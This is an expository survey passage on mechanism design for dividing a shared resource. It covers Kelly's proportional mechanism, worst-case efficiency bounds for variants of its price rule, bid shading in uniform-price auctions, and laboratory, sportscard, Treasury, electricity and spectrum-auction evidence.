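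The proof of the three-quarters bound fails here. It replaces each utility curve with a line that has the same slope at the user's equilibrium amount, but that amount is now random, so there is no single slope to use. The same problem arises in coarse correlated equilibria, which describe the long-run behavior of users who follow no-regret learning rules. In these equilibria, bids are random and may depend on each other, and no user could do better on average by switching to one fixed bid.

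For a single capacity and concave, nonnegative utilities that never decrease, Caragiannis and Voudouris (2018), in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, prove a bound of one half. It covers two cases:

- coarse correlated equilibria, if users know each other's utilities
- Bayes–Nash equilibria, if the users' utilities are drawn independently

The best earlier guarantee, from Syrgkanis and Tardos, was 26.8 percent.

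For each user, the proof considers the alternative bid zW, where z is the user's amount in the best division of a capacity of 1 and W is the expected total of the others' bids. If the others' bids total exactly W, this bid buys z/(1 + z) units, which is at least z/2. Since the utility is concave, that amount is worth at least half as much as z units. Caragiannis and Voudouris show that this remains true on average when the others' total is random.

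At equilibrium, each user's expected payoff is at least what the alternative bid would give, which is half the value of z units, minus zW. The z's sum to 1, so the payoffs of all users add up to at least half the maximum total utility, minus the total of the bids. Payoffs plus bids equal total utility, so total utility is at least half the maximum.

This method cannot prove a better bound, because its inequality has no slack in the worst case for the three-quarters theorem. In that case, the payoffs add up to about 1/4 and the high-value user faces bids of 1/4 from the crowd. Half the maximum total utility, minus those bids, is also 1/4.

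Caragiannis and Voudouris leave open whether the true guarantee in these two cases is three quarters. They also show that if users both have private utilities and can correlate their bids, total utility can be as low as 71.5 percent of the maximum. The proof of the one-half bound does not cover correlated utilities, because a user could then use their own utility to help predict how much the others will bid.

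### Several goods and hidden utilities

With several goods, nearly all of the total utility can be lost under incomplete information, even when every utility function is concave. Christodoulou and colleagues give an example with two users and m links. The first user needs equal amounts of every link, so their utility is the smallest amount they get on any link. The second user wants only one link, chosen at random, and values it at 1/√m per unit. The first user doesn't know which link it is.

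With 100 links, the second user bids about 0.0083 on the link they want. The first user has to bid on every link and bids only about 0.0008 on each. The first user gets an eleventh of the capacity on the contested link, so the other 99 links are almost useless to them. Total utility is 0.18, compared with 1 if the first user got everything. With m links, total utility is 2/(√m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows.

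If the first user knew which link the other wanted, they would bid only on that link and request the others for free. They would then get 10/11 of that link, and total utility would be 0.918.

The example depends on the first user needing the links together. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that total utility at equilibrium is at least half of the maximum if all utilities are subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. The bound holds for any number of goods. It covers Bayes–Nash equilibria when utilities are drawn independently, and coarse correlated equilibria when users know each other's utilities.

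The proof uses a random alternative bid. For each good, the user draws a number from the distribution of the others' total bid, and bids that number times the amount they would get in the best division. The draw and the others' actual total are equally likely to occur with their values swapped. The amounts bought in the two cases add up to at least the best-division amount, so on average the user gets at least half of that amount's value.

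The bound of one half for subadditive utilities is tight in the limit of many goods. In the example that approaches it, both users choose their bids at random, and their utilities are not concave because they jump when a user's amount crosses a threshold.

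## Uniform prices that respond less to each bid

In the worst case for Kelly's mechanism, the high-value user stops at half of the capacity because buying more would raise the price of the half they already hold. The operator can weaken this effect and still charge one price and ask each user for one number. In Kelly's mechanism the price rises by 1 percent when total bids do. Suppose the operator instead sets

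λ = (Σbⱼ / C)^ψ,

where bⱼ is user j's bid. Shares are still proportional to the bids, and user i still pays λxᵢ. The exponent ψ is the responsiveness of the price. At ψ = 1 this is Kelly's mechanism, and at ψ = 1/4 a 1 percent rise in total bids raises the price by only about a quarter of a percent. The bid is no longer an amount of money, since λxᵢ equals bᵢ only when ψ = 1.

Price takers still reach the best division for any ψ, since at any price a user can get any amount by choosing the right bid.

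### The equilibrium condition

Let S be the total of the bids. If user i raises their bid by a small unit, they get (C − xᵢ)/S more capacity, and the price rises by ψλ/S. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the price impact:

μᵢ = ψλ/(C − xᵢ).

This is ψ times the price impact in Kelly's mechanism at the same price and amounts. Putting it into the best-response condition, Uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ + μᵢxᵢ, gives

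Uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ(1 + ψxᵢ/(C − xᵢ)).

The term after the 1 measures the shading. A user with half of the capacity stops buying when the next unit is worth (1 + ψ) times the price. In the running example with two users, marginal utility is 5 at the equal split, so the equilibrium price is 5/(1 + ψ). That is 2.5 in Kelly's mechanism (ψ = 1), 4 at ψ = 1/4 and 1 at ψ = 4.

The difference arises because a user who tries to push the price down now loses capacity to rivals faster. A bid of b acts as the demand curve b/p^(1/ψ), so when the price falls by 1 percent, rivals want about 1/ψ percent more capacity. That is about 1 percent more in Kelly's mechanism, where ψ = 1, and 4 percent more at ψ = 1/4.

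### Why Kelly's rule looked like the best one

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, asked whether any other single-price rule could beat the three-quarters guarantee. They considered mechanisms in which each user's number picks a demand curve from a family that the operator has fixed in advance. The family has to meet three conditions:

1. **A unique price.** The curves change smoothly with the price and with the user's number. For any capacity, any number of users above one and any bids that are not all zero, exactly one positive price clears the market.
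2. **Concave payoffs.** A price-anticipating user's payoff is a concave function of their own number, whatever their utility, the capacity and the others' bids.
3. **Full expressiveness.** At any price, a user can ask for any amount by choosing the right number.

They proved that Kelly's mechanism has the best worst case among mechanisms that meet these conditions. All others can fall below three quarters of the maximum total utility, except versions of Kelly's that only rescale the bids.

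The conditions imply proportional shares, though they do not mention them. In a very large market no user can move the price p, so a user who values each unit at a gets a payoff of (a − p) times the amount they ask for. This payoff must be concave in the user's bid whether a is above or below p, so the amount must be a straight-line function of the bid. By the expressiveness condition, the line starts at zero. Demand at any price is therefore proportional to the bid, and so are the shares. The mechanisms can differ only in how the price depends on the total of the bids.

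The price rule need not be a power function. Johari and Tsitsiklis found that the worst case depends on the highest responsiveness the rule reaches or approaches at any level of bids. For example, if r is the total of the bids per unit of capacity and the price is r + r², responsiveness rises from 1 toward 2 as bids grow, so the guarantee is about 66 percent, the same as for ψ = 2.

The result extends to networks where users bid separately on each link. If every link has to use a mechanism from this class, the worst-case outcome is best when they all use Kelly's. Maheswaran and Başar earlier reached a similar conclusion for a different class, in which shares are proportional to bids and each user pays a convex function of their own bid. In that class, users generally pay different prices per unit.

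### The condition that rules out a less responsive price

The concavity condition excludes every ψ below 1. In the ψ family, user i pays

λxᵢ = C^(1−ψ) · bᵢ / S^(1−ψ).

When ψ is below 1, each further unit of bid adds less to the payment than the one before. Suppose the capacity is 1, the rival bids 1 and ψ = 1/4. A bid of 1 costs 0.59, a bid of 2 costs 0.88 and a bid of 3 costs 1.06. For a user who barely values the capacity, the payoff is almost exactly minus this payment, so it falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the bid rises. The payoff is therefore convex in the bid, and the condition fails.

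Relabeling the bids does not help, because the theorem covers every way of assigning numbers to demand curves. Johari admitted in his thesis that requiring concave payoffs was debatable. He included the requirement to guarantee that an equilibrium exists and that the first-order conditions are enough to find it.

Neither of these actually needs concavity. Caragiannis and colleagues showed in June 2026 that for ψ between 0 and 1, each user's payoff still has a single peak when somebody else is bidding. Multiplying the slope of the payoff by S²/C gives

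Uᵢ′(xᵢ)·B − (S/C)^ψ · (B + ψbᵢ),

where B is the total of the others' bids. As user i bids more, the first term never rises and the part being subtracted grows, so the slope changes sign only once. The payoff rises to its best point and then falls, and the first-order condition identifies that point. They proved that an equilibrium always exists, and that it is unique if the utilities are increasing and differentiable. As in the Kelly game, the equilibrium maximizes a sum of modified utilities. The slope of each is Uᵢ′(x) divided by 1 + ψx/(C − x).

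### Scaled curves and their multiplier

Caragiannis and colleagues arrived at the same family through the scaled curves described earlier. With their choice of fixed function, a user who reports the number θᵢ has the curve

θᵢ · x^(1−α)/(1 − α),

with α between 0 and 1, or θᵢ log x at α = 1. The slope of the curve is θᵢ/x^α, and setting it equal to the clearing price λ gives xᵢ = (θᵢ/λ)^(1/α). Because the amounts add up to C,

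λ = (Σθⱼ^(1/α) / C)^α.

If we call θᵢ^(1/α) the bid, this is the earlier price rule with ψ = α.

The number θᵢ is easier to interpret than bᵢ. At equilibrium it equals λxᵢ^α, which is the user's total payment when α = 1 and approaches the price per unit as α goes to zero. Cutting θᵢ by 1 percent lowers the price by a percentage that doesn't depend on α, but the amount of capacity the user gives up does. A user with half of the capacity loses about 0.5 percent of that share at α = 1 and 2 percent at α = 1/4.

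When α is very small, the division is very sensitive to bids. At α = 0.01, if one of two equal users cuts their bid by 1 percent, their share drops from 50 to 27 percent, while the price falls by only 0.4 percent. This makes shading unattractive, but a small error in a bid can also move a large part of the capacity.

### One formula for the worst case

The argument for the three-quarters bound carries over, and the worst case again sets one linear user with a value of 1 per unit against a crowd whose value is just above the price. With a capacity of 1, if the high-value user gets d, the equilibrium condition sets the price at (1 − d)/(1 − d + ψd), and total utility is

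d + (1 − d)²/(1 − d + ψd).

This is smallest at d = 1/(1 + √ψ), where it equals

(1 + 2√ψ)/(1 + √ψ)².

Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound for responsiveness between 0 and 1, and showed that games with linear utilities come arbitrarily close to it. Johari and Tsitsiklis had given a different-looking formula for ψ above 1:

(2ψ² − 3ψ√ψ + √ψ) / ((ψ − 1)²√ψ).

The two formulas are equal. With r = √ψ, the numerator is r(2r³ − 3r² + 1) = r(r − 1)²(2r + 1), and the denominator is r(r − 1)²(r + 1)². Canceling the common factors leaves (1 + 2r)/(1 + r)². The 2009 and 2026 papers therefore describe two halves of one curve, which meet at Kelly's mechanism. Kelly's mechanism is the best on its half because it is the endpoint where the price responds least.

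| ψ | Worst-case efficiency ratio | Price of anarchy | High-value user's share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.556 | 1.8 | 0.333 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.75 | 1.333 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.889 | 1.125 | 0.667 |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 1.008 | 0.909 |

The worst-case loss is (√ψ/(1 + √ψ))², so it is close to ψ itself when ψ is tiny.

In 2004, Johari built a two-user mechanism with a single unit price that can get arbitrarily close to full efficiency. Caragiannis and colleagues later described theirs as the first such mechanism. In Johari's, user 1 pays θ₁ − γθ₂ and user 2 pays θ₂ − γθ₁, or nothing if the result is negative, with γ between 0 and 1. The price is the total payment divided by the capacity. If user 1 cuts their number by 1, their own payment falls by 1 but the rival's rises by γ, so the total falls by only 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the price in the two-user example is 4.75 instead of Kelly's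 2.5. Johari proved that the efficiency ratio approaches 1 as γ does, but his proof works only for two users. The mechanism falls outside the 2009 class because each user's demand depends on the rival's number.

### At the first-price limit

As ψ goes to zero, the mechanism approaches the first-price auction in which tied highest bidders split the capacity equally. Caragiannis and colleagues report that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as ψ goes to zero but can be n/2 in the auction itself.

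Their example does not establish this. It has n users who each value the first 1/n of the capacity at n per unit and have no use for more, so the highest total value is n. They claim that it is an equilibrium for two users to bid 1 and the rest to bid 0, which gives a total of 2. But with three or more users, a third user who also bids 1 gets a third of the capacity, which is worth 1 to them and costs 1/3, so their payoff rises from 0 to 2/3. The example would work if every winner paid the full bid of 1 regardless of how much they received, but in this mechanism they pay 1 per unit.

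A smaller break does occur between tiny positive ψ and the auction. In the earlier example, where users with marginal utilities 15 − x and 10 − x share 10 units, the equilibrium for tiny positive ψ is close to the best division of 7.5 and 2.5, which has a total utility of 106.25. The auction's only equilibrium outcome is an equal split at a price of 7.5, with a total utility of 100. When two users have linear utilities with different values, the auction has no equilibrium, because the high-value user always wants to bid slightly less while still winning.

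### Experiments with learning users

Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated users who learn by the Hedge algorithm. Each user picks a bid at random from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, gradually favoring the bids that would have done best so far. User i's utility is ζᵢx^β, with a random ζᵢ and β equal to 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With five users, the most that anyone could gain by switching to another bid shrank toward zero over time for all three values of β.

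They then compared the average total utility for different values of α. When all the ζᵢ came from the same range, 0 to 1, α made almost no difference. With ten linear users, for example, the total was between 0.80 and 0.81 for every α. In a harder test, they drew one user's ζ from 0.9 to 1 and everyone else's from 0 to 0.1, so that the best division gives most or all of the capacity to one user. The totals for linear utilities were:

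| α | 2 users | 3 users | 5 users | 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.922 |
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.639 | 0.504 |

Lower values of α generally did better, and their advantage grew with the number of users. With two users, however, α = 0.25 beat α = 0.1 for all three values of β.

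The Kelly row probably makes that mechanism look worse than it is. In these games, the Kelly equilibrium price is below 0.1, so the equilibrium condition gives the high-value user more than 8/9 of the capacity. Total utility at equilibrium is therefore above 0.8 in every draw, compared with 0.504 in the simulation with ten users. The grid of bids is a likely cause, because at the Kelly equilibrium every low-value user would bid less than 0.01, the smallest positive bid available. The grid distorts these users' choices much less when α = 0.1, because they submit larger numbers at lower α. At a price of 0.09, for example, a user with 2 percent of the capacity submits 0.0018 in Kelly's mechanism but 0.06 when α = 0.1.

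### What happens to the price

An efficient division does not imply that the price is back at its price-taking level. Take the earlier example of two linear users who value one unit of capacity at 1 and a < 1, where price takers would pay 1. If t is the ratio of the high-value user's amount to the low-value user's, the equilibrium conditions are

1 = λ(1 + ψt) and a = λ(1 + ψ/t).

Solving them for a = 0.6 gives:

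| ψ | Price | High-value user's amount | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.579 | 0.832 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 1/4 | 0.556 | 0.761 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.985 | 0.994 |

As ψ goes to zero, the high-value user gets almost everything and total utility approaches its maximum, but the price rises only to 0.6 because the second condition keeps λ below a. With a = 0.1 and ψ = 0.01, total utility is 99.9 percent of the maximum, but the price is still 90 percent below the price-taking level.

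The high-value user's price impact, μ = ψλ/(1 − x₁), does not vanish as ψ goes to 0, because the amount left for the rival, 1 − x₁, shrinks in proportion to ψ. In the limit, μ is 1 − a, so the last unit costs the user a directly and 1 − a through the higher price, which add up to its value of 1.

The revenue results in the 2026 paper are consistent with this. Their benchmark is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which makes truthful reporting optimal by charging each user for the utility the others lose because of them. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the single-price mechanism raises at least 1/(1 + α) of VCG's revenue if all utilities are linear, or if there are two users with any concave utilities. For n users with identical concave utilities, the fraction is at least (n − 1)/(n − 1 + α). They don't prove such a bound for three or more users with different curved utilities.

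For linear utilities the proof is short. VCG's revenue is the second-highest value per unit, and the user with that value holds at most half of the capacity at equilibrium. The equilibrium condition then implies that their value is at most (1 + α) times the price.

VCG's revenue can be far below what price takers would pay. In the example with two linear users, VCG's revenue is *a*, so when *a* = 0.6, a mechanism that matches VCG collects 0.6, while price takers would pay 1. In the running example with two users, VCG and Kelly's mechanism each raise 25, half of the 50 that price takers would pay, and the single price at ψ = 1/4 raises 40.

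Lowering ψ toward zero does bring the price back to its truthful level when the best division gives capacity to more than one user and the utilities are strictly concave. No user's share then approaches the whole capacity, so the shading term ψxᵢ/(C − xᵢ) goes to zero with ψ for every user. In the running example with two users, the price at ψ = 0.01 is 4.95, 1 percent below the truthful price of 5.

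## Submitting whole demand curves: theory, laboratory and field

In Kelly's mechanism and its less responsive variants, the operator fixes the shape of the demand curves, and each user only scales one. Many real auctions let bidders choose the whole curve. Bidders in US Treasury auctions state how much debt they want at various prices, and since November 1998 every winner has paid the clearing price. Most wholesale electricity markets also use a single clearing price, with generators submitting supply curves.

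A user's best-response condition is still Uᵢ′(x) = λ + μᵢx, but rivals now choose the slopes of their own curves. When one shades, its curve gets steeper, which raises μ for everyone else.

### Equilibrium with straight-line reports

Ausubel and colleagues solve this game for n users who all have marginal utility v − ρx and do not know how much capacity will be on sale. They look for an equilibrium in which every report is a straight line.

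1. Suppose each rival reports a line with steepness s. The earlier formula for price impact then gives μ = s/(n − 1).
2. The user's best report lies below the true curve by μx at every amount x, so its steepness is ρ + μ.
3. In equilibrium all users report the same line, so s = ρ + μ. Combining this with the first step gives μ = ρ/(n − 2).

Each user therefore reports the marginal utility

v − ((n − 1)/(n − 2))ρx.

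If the rivals were truthful, the price impact would be only ρ/(n − 1). It is larger in equilibrium because each user's shading gives the others a reason to shade more. With four users in the running example, truthful curves have steepness 1. The best reply to them has steepness 1.33, the best reply to that has steepness 1.44, and repeated replies converge to 1.5. With two users, the steepness goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and keeps rising, which is why the formula requires more than two users.

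Each user in the running example gets 5 units, so the equilibrium price is

10 − 5(n − 1)/(n − 2) = 5(n − 3)/(n − 2).

| Users | Truthful price | Price in the Kelly game | Price with whole curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

With three users, everyone reports 10 − 2x, and together they demand exactly the 15 available units at a price of zero. Each gets 5 units for free. A user who took a sixth unit would raise the price to 1 and pay 6 in total for an extra unit worth 4.5.

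Users have more power over the price when they submit whole demand curves than in the Kelly game, even though they can describe their utility much more fully. In the Kelly game, users can't make their demand curve steeper without also changing how much they ask for. With four users, the curve's steepness at the equilibrium is 0.75 in the Kelly game and 1.5 when users submit whole curves, and the price impact is 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. The difference shrinks as the number of users grows.

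### Why large users get too little

A user's shading, μx, grows with the capacity they get. Identical users shade by the same amount, so the division stays efficient. When users differ, the ones who want the most capacity shade the most.

Ausubel and colleagues note that the same formula holds when users have different private values of v. Suppose four users share 20 units, one with marginal utility 14 − x and three with 10 − x.

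| | Truthful | Kelly game | Whole curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 4.47 | 3.5 |
| Large user's amount | 8 | 7.08 | 7 |
| Each small user's amount | 4 | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| Total utility | 176 | 175.4 | 175.3 |

When users submit whole demand curves, the large user values its next unit at 7, while the small users hold units worth only 5.67 to them. Total utility falls by less than half a percent, and the price falls by 42 percent.

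### Efficient equilibria are the exception

Ausubel and colleagues prove that misallocation of this kind is almost unavoidable in a second model, where each user values every unit equally up to a personal limit and knows their own value per unit but not the others'. When the values are private and independent, an efficient equilibrium exists only if all users have the same limit and the capacity is a whole multiple of it.

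1. In an efficient division, the user with the highest value fills their limit before anyone else gets a unit. This user must therefore bid at least as much for their last unit as a user with a slightly lower value bids for the first. This has to be true at every level of value, so users must bid the same price for all their units.
2. When the others bid this way, a user's bids on a small enough amount never set the price, so it is best to bid the true value there. Given the first step, the user must then bid the true value on every unit.
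3. This is not a best response for a user who might win only part of their limit, because their own bids on the remaining units would then set the price they pay.

Suppose three users with a limit of 6 units each compete for 10 units, which they value at 10, 8 and 5 per unit. If they bid truthfully, they get 6, 4 and 0 units, and the price is 8. The second user's unfilled bids set this price, so that user's payoff is zero. By bidding 8 for the first 4 units and less than 5 for the other 2, the second user would still get 4 units but at a price of 5, for a payoff of 12.

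But the user has to choose these bids before learning the others' values. If the rivals turn out to value the units at 7 and 4, the user should get 6 units but gets only 4, and the rival with a value of 7 gets the other 6. A limit of 5 units per user would avoid this problem, because the top two users would get 5 units each and the third user's losing bid would set the price.

The theorem also covers users whose values depend on each other's information, under an extra symmetry condition. It does not apply if capacity is worth the same to everyone, since every division is then efficient.

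### Many equilibria, some with very low prices

If users know the capacity in advance, only one point on each curve affects the outcome, so users can choose the rest to make it expensive for anyone else to take more. Ausubel and colleagues credit Robert Wilson with first noticing, in 1979, that such auctions have many equilibria. In 1993 Kerry Back and Jaime Zender showed that a uniform-price auction can raise less than one in which winners pay their own bids.

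Low prices are possible even with many users. Suppose ten users share 50 units in the running example. Each reports the true marginal utility, 10 − x, for the first 4.375 units, and then the steeper line 9(5 − x), which reaches zero at 5 units. Everyone gets 5 units at a price of zero. If one user takes a sixth unit, the nine rivals each give up a ninth of a unit and the price rises to 1. The user then pays 6 in total to gain a unit worth 4.5, so nobody gains by asking for more. One user misreporting against nine truthful rivals could not push the price below 4.44.

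Demand curves that are flatter near 5 units support a higher price. If their steepness there is s, μ is s/9 and the best-response condition becomes 5 = λ + 5s/9. Any price from 0 to 5 satisfies this for some s, so there are many equilibria, whereas the Kelly game has only one.

The guarantee that total utility is at least three quarters of the maximum also no longer holds. Suppose two users have linear utilities, and one unit of capacity is worth 1 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The high-value user reports a marginal utility of 0.1 − 0.2x at x units, and the low-value user reports 1 − 2x. Each gets half of the capacity for free, and neither can gain by changing their report. Total utility is 0.55, compared with 0.918 in the Kelly game. In this equilibrium the low-value user bids up to ten times what the capacity is worth to them, which is safe only while the other user keeps the price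 low.

### How uncertain supply narrows the range

These equilibria break down if users are unsure how much capacity will be on sale, because any point on a curve might then set the price. Suppose the ten users above submit their curves but only 40 units are available. The price is 6 and everyone gets 4 units. The rivals' curves are truthful there, so μ is 1/9 and another unit really costs 6.44. It is worth only 6, so each user would have done better by shading.

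The best-response condition now has to hold at every amount that could occur. If b(x) is the reported marginal utility, the price impact at x is −b′(x)/(n − 1), so in the running example

10 − x = b(x) − x·b′(x)/(n − 1).

The solutions are

b(x) = 10 − ((n − 1)/(n − 2))x + K·xⁿ⁻¹,

where K can be any constant that keeps the curve sloping down and the price from going below zero. The straight-line equilibrium is the case K = 0. With ten users, the last term is tiny except at the largest amounts. If the supply could be anything up to 8 units per user, the price when it turns out to be 5 units per user has to be between 4.36 and 4.39. If users knew that the supply was 5 units per user, the price could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

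Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer developed this argument in 1989 for sellers who face uncertain demand. Ausubel and colleagues report that, with quadratic costs and no upper limit on the uncertainty, only the straight-line equilibrium remains. When the uncertainty is limited, as it is here, other equilibria remain too.

### Two items and two bidders

Low-price equilibria can also exist when bidders are unsure of each other's values. Suppose two bidders compete for two identical items, and the price is the highest losing bid. Each bidder has a value v, drawn at random from 0 to 100, that is the same for either item. Ausubel and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which each bidder bids v for one item and zero for the other, so each always wins one item at a price of zero.

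To see why a bidder keeps the second bid b at zero, consider raising it by 1:

- There is a chance of about 1 in 100 that this wins the second item, for a gain of about v − b.
- With a probability of (100 − b)/100, the rival's value is above b. The bidder then still wins one item but pays 1 more for it.

The net effect is (v − 100)/100, which is negative for any v below 100.

In this equilibrium, the two items are worth 100 in total to their winners on average. That total would be 133 if the higher-value bidder won both, so the expected efficiency ratio is 75 percent. Truthful bidding on both items is also an equilibrium, with average revenue of 67, but it stops being one if the second item is worth even slightly less to each bidder than the first. The zero-price equilibrium is then the only one in which both bidders use the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher.

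### Laboratory experiments

The optimal strategy is hard to work out, so researchers have tested whether people find it. In *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1999) had each participant bid against three or five computer rivals, which wanted one item each and bid their true value. Two items were on sale, and the participant wanted both and valued them equally. All values were random amounts up to $7.50. Whatever the number of rivals, the best strategy was to bid the true value for the first item and zero for the second. Bidding the true value for both cost a participant about a third of the highest possible expected profit.

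After 13 paid rounds of practice, participants bid more than 5 cents below value on 61 percent of second items, but on only 12 percent of first items. They rarely shaded all the way to zero. The 44 participants fell into four groups:

| Behavior | Participants |
|---|---|
| Often bid above value on the first item, which can only lose money | 15 |
| Shaded the second bid, but not enough | 15 |
| Bid close to optimally on both items | 8 |
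| Bid close to truthfully on both items | 6 |

Participants bid much better in an ascending-price version, where they watched the price rise and saw each rival drop out. Only 11 percent of second bids affected the price, compared with 32 percent when bids were sealed. Once a single rival was left, a participant could drop one item and win the other immediately at a known profit. When Kagel and Levin hid the rivals' exits, bidding was about as poor as with sealed bids, so the rising price alone did not explain the improvement. They also ran an ascending auction with VCG payments, where truthful bidding is best, and participants shaded only 21 percent of their second bids.

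Human rivals, unlike computer ones, can learn to cooperate. In *Bidding Behavior in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Engelmann and Grimm (2007) had pairs of students play the two-item game above ten times with the same partner. In the sealed-bid version, one person bid zero for the second item nine times, and nobody else did so. In the ascending version, participants dropped one item at a price of zero 33 times, more often in the second half of the experiment. Three of the ten pairs did this almost every round, so each partner got one item for free.

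The ascending format makes this kind of cooperation easier because one bidder can propose a split by immediately dropping an item, and the other can accept by doing the same. It also made the outcome less efficient. The higher-value bidder won 74 percent of the items in the ascending auctions, compared with 81 percent in the sealed-bid ones, and the bidders obtained 88 percent of the maximum total value, compared with 93 percent.

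Kasberger and Woodward (2025), in *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information*, offer an explanation for why second bids are low but seldom zero. They assume that bidders know nothing about their rivals and choose the bid with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the profit they could miss out on compared with the best possible bid. In the two-item game, a second bid of b can cause two kinds of regret:

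- The bid sets the price when the rivals would have let the bidder have one item for free. The regret is b.
- A slightly higher bid would have won the second item too. The regret can be close to v − b.

The larger of the two is smallest at b = v/2, so a bidder who follows this rule bids half of their value for the second item. Kasberger and Woodward argue that their model fits Engelmann and Grimm's data better than equilibrium does, though only qualitatively. The model also applies when bidders' values are too varied to calculate an equilibrium.

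### Field experiments with sportscards

In *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) went to a sportscard show in Orlando, Florida, and ran 164 sealed-bid auctions, each with two bidders and two identical cards. Half used a uniform price and half used VCG payments. Each bidder took part in only one auction, and some were professional dealers. The cards had book values of about $70 or $3.

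| | VCG payments | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|
| **$70 card, collectors** | | |
| Average first bid | $51.82 | $62.35 |
| Average second bid | $28.82 | $16.62 |
| Average revenue per auction | $51.06 | $48.71 |
| **$70 card, dealers** | | |
| Average first bid | $49.60 | $62.67 |
| Average second bid | $41.77 | $30.60 |
| Average revenue per auction | $72.87 | $76.13 |

For the expensive cards, second bids were $11 to $12 lower under the uniform price, as the theory predicts. For the $3 cards, the differences were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because bidders had little to gain from working out a strategy. Across all cards, the two bidders split the pair in 65 percent of the uniform-price auctions and 42 percent of the others.

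In theory, bidding the true value for the first card is best under both rules, but first bids on the expensive cards were $11 to $13 higher under the uniform price. List and Lucking-Reiley knew of no theory that explains this. The higher first bids may be one reason why revenue did not differ significantly between the two formats. The extra splits suggest inefficiency but do not prove it, because List and Lucking-Reiley could not observe what the cards were worth to the bidders.

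With only two bidders per auction, each has a strong influence on the price. Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Reiley (2006), in *Demand Reduction in Multi-Unit Auctions with Varying Numbers of Bidders*, extended the theory and the sportscard experiments to auctions with more bidders. They found, as Ausubel and colleagues summarize it, that demand reduction diminishes with competition but does not vanish. In the 2006 paper's model, a bidder in a very large auction still shades considerably but would earn almost as much by bidding truthfully.

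### Treasury and electricity auctions

In real markets, researchers usually see the bids but not the bidders' values. They can estimate a bidder's price impact μ from the rivals' curves and add μx back to the bid to infer the marginal value. This method assumes that bidders choose their best responses, so it cannot by itself show that they do. In some electricity markets, researchers can instead estimate the generators' costs directly and compare them with the bids.

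Ausubel and colleagues cite two studies in which straight-line equilibria describe the data well, one by Ali Hortaçsu on Turkish Treasury auctions and one by Hortaçsu and Steven Puller on the Texas electricity market. In the Turkish auctions, winners paid their own bids. Hortaçsu and David McAdams estimated in 2010 that a uniform price would have raised less money, but they could not rule out that the two formats raise the same amount on average.

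Market power is plausible even in large Treasury auctions, since the top five bidders in the US typically buy almost half of each issue. The US Treasury tested uniform pricing from 1992 before adopting it for all its marketable securities. The evidence on revenue was inconclusive, but the share bought by the top five fell by 10 percentage points. We would expect this if large bidders shade the most and leave room for smaller ones, but Ausubel and colleagues point out that a uniform price also helps small bidders because they no longer have to guess the clearing price to avoid overpaying.

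In electricity auctions, sellers overstate their costs to raise the price, and the more power they sell, the more they gain from doing so. Catherine Wolfram found evidence of this in the early years of the electricity market in England and Wales. In California, spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2 billion in the summer of 1999 to $9 billion in the summer of 2000. Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed more than half of the increase to market power.

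### Spectrum auctions

Governments often sell several similar radio spectrum licenses at once in ascending auctions. The prices of these licenses tend to stay close together, so bidders have much the same reason to reduce demand as under a uniform price. Ausubel and colleagues describe several cases.

- **United States, 1994.** The paging company PageNet stopped bidding on a third large license before the price reached what the license was worth to it, because it expected a third bid to drive up the price of all of them.
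- **Germany, 1999.** Two main bidders competed for ten blocks of spectrum. The auction ended after two rounds, with five blocks each.
- **Germany, August 2000.** Deutsche Telekom kept bidding for three blocks for about 40 rounds after it could probably have ended the auction by settling for two. It ended up with two blocks anyway and paid about $2 billion more for them.
- **Austria, November 2000.** Nearly the same companies bid under nearly the same rules as in Germany three months earlier. All but one reduced their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction ended at prices only 15 percent above the starting level.

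The Austrian outcome suggests that the bidders had learned from the German one. Learning can take longer in other markets. Kasberger and Woodward cite a study of a deregulated British electricity market in which equilibrium explained the bids only after three to four years.

How much bidders know about each other also affects the operator's revenue. In the two-item game, Kasberger and Woodward find that revenue is higher if bidders know nothing about their rivals, because they then cannot settle on the zero-price equilibrium. But if many similar bidders compete, revenue is higher when they know how similar they are, because they then bid more aggressively. An operator who publishes past bids could therefore raise or lower later prices, depending on the market.

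## Payment rules that remove the gain from misreporting

Bidders in a uniform-price auction shade their bids because each extra unit raises the price of the units they already have. An operator can remove this motive by charging for each unit separately, so that the price of the last unit doesn't affect the price of the earlier ones.

### Why charging the clearing price cannot work

Suppose the operator always picks the division that maximizes total reported utility, and the other users' reports are fixed. Under a strategy-proof rule, any two reports by user i that lead to the same amount must also lead to the same payment. Otherwise, the user would send the report with the lower payment even when the other was true. The payment can therefore depend on the user's own report only through the amount x, so the user in effect chooses from a price list T(x).

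Let P(x) be the price on user i's residual supply line at x units, which is what one more unit is worth to the other users. The best division gives user i the amount at which Uᵢ′(x) = P(x), while a user choosing from the price list stops where Uᵢ′(x) = T′(x). These amounts must agree for every utility the user might have. If enough utilities are possible, T′(x) must therefore equal P(x) at every amount x. So T(x) is the area under the residual supply line from 0 to x, plus a constant that can depend only on the others' reports.

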